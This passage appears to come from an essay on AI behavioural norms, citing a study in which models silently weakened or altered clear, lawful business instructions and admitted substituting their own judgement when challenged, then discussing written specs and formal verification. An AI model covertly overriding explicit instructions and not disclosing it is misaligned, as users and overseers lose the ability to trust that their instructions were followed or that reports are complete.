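Relying on a model's judgement also has drawbacks, especially when the model does not disclose it. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. The models could suggest changes but had to keep them separate from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 43% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with an average of 6% for the other 13 models. AlShikh challenged 65 of these changes, and about three-quarters of Claude's replies were admissions that it had substituted its own judgement.

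Given these figures, a user cannot assume that a capable model has followed a clear instruction. The figures do not measure whether the changes were wise, and some may have protected the user from a mistake. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. This difference may not explain the results, because the models also differ in many other ways.

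OpenAI gives another reason to write norms down. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective standard, but it does not determine which trade-offs to make when people's values differ. If a model's only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have no text to refer to when debating what it should refuse. This is a good argument for explicit norms, but not necessarily for formal ones, since the Spec is in English and OpenAI wrote it mainly for people.

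Translating such a text into logic introduces errors, as Horner and colleagues found. Newer models probably make fewer of them, but a prover cannot detect that a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning. The risk is greatest when the translation replaces the text and a machine acts on it directly. The risk is smaller when people use the translation only to look for problems, because they can check each reported conflict against the original wording and dismiss false alarms. Even then, a mistranslation can hide a real conflict.

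The cost of proofs will probably become a weaker objection. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper, and pointed out that a language model's mistakes do little harm in a proof because the proof checker rejects them and the model can try again. It could then become practical to recheck a long rulebook after every revision.

A proof covers only what somebody has formalised. This matters less for ordinary software, because programmers agree that a program should not crash with a memory error and can state that requirement precisely. People agree less about when a promise of privacy should give way to a patient's safety. A prover could verify that one care robot always puts safety first and that another always keeps its promise, but neither proof would show which robot has the right priority.
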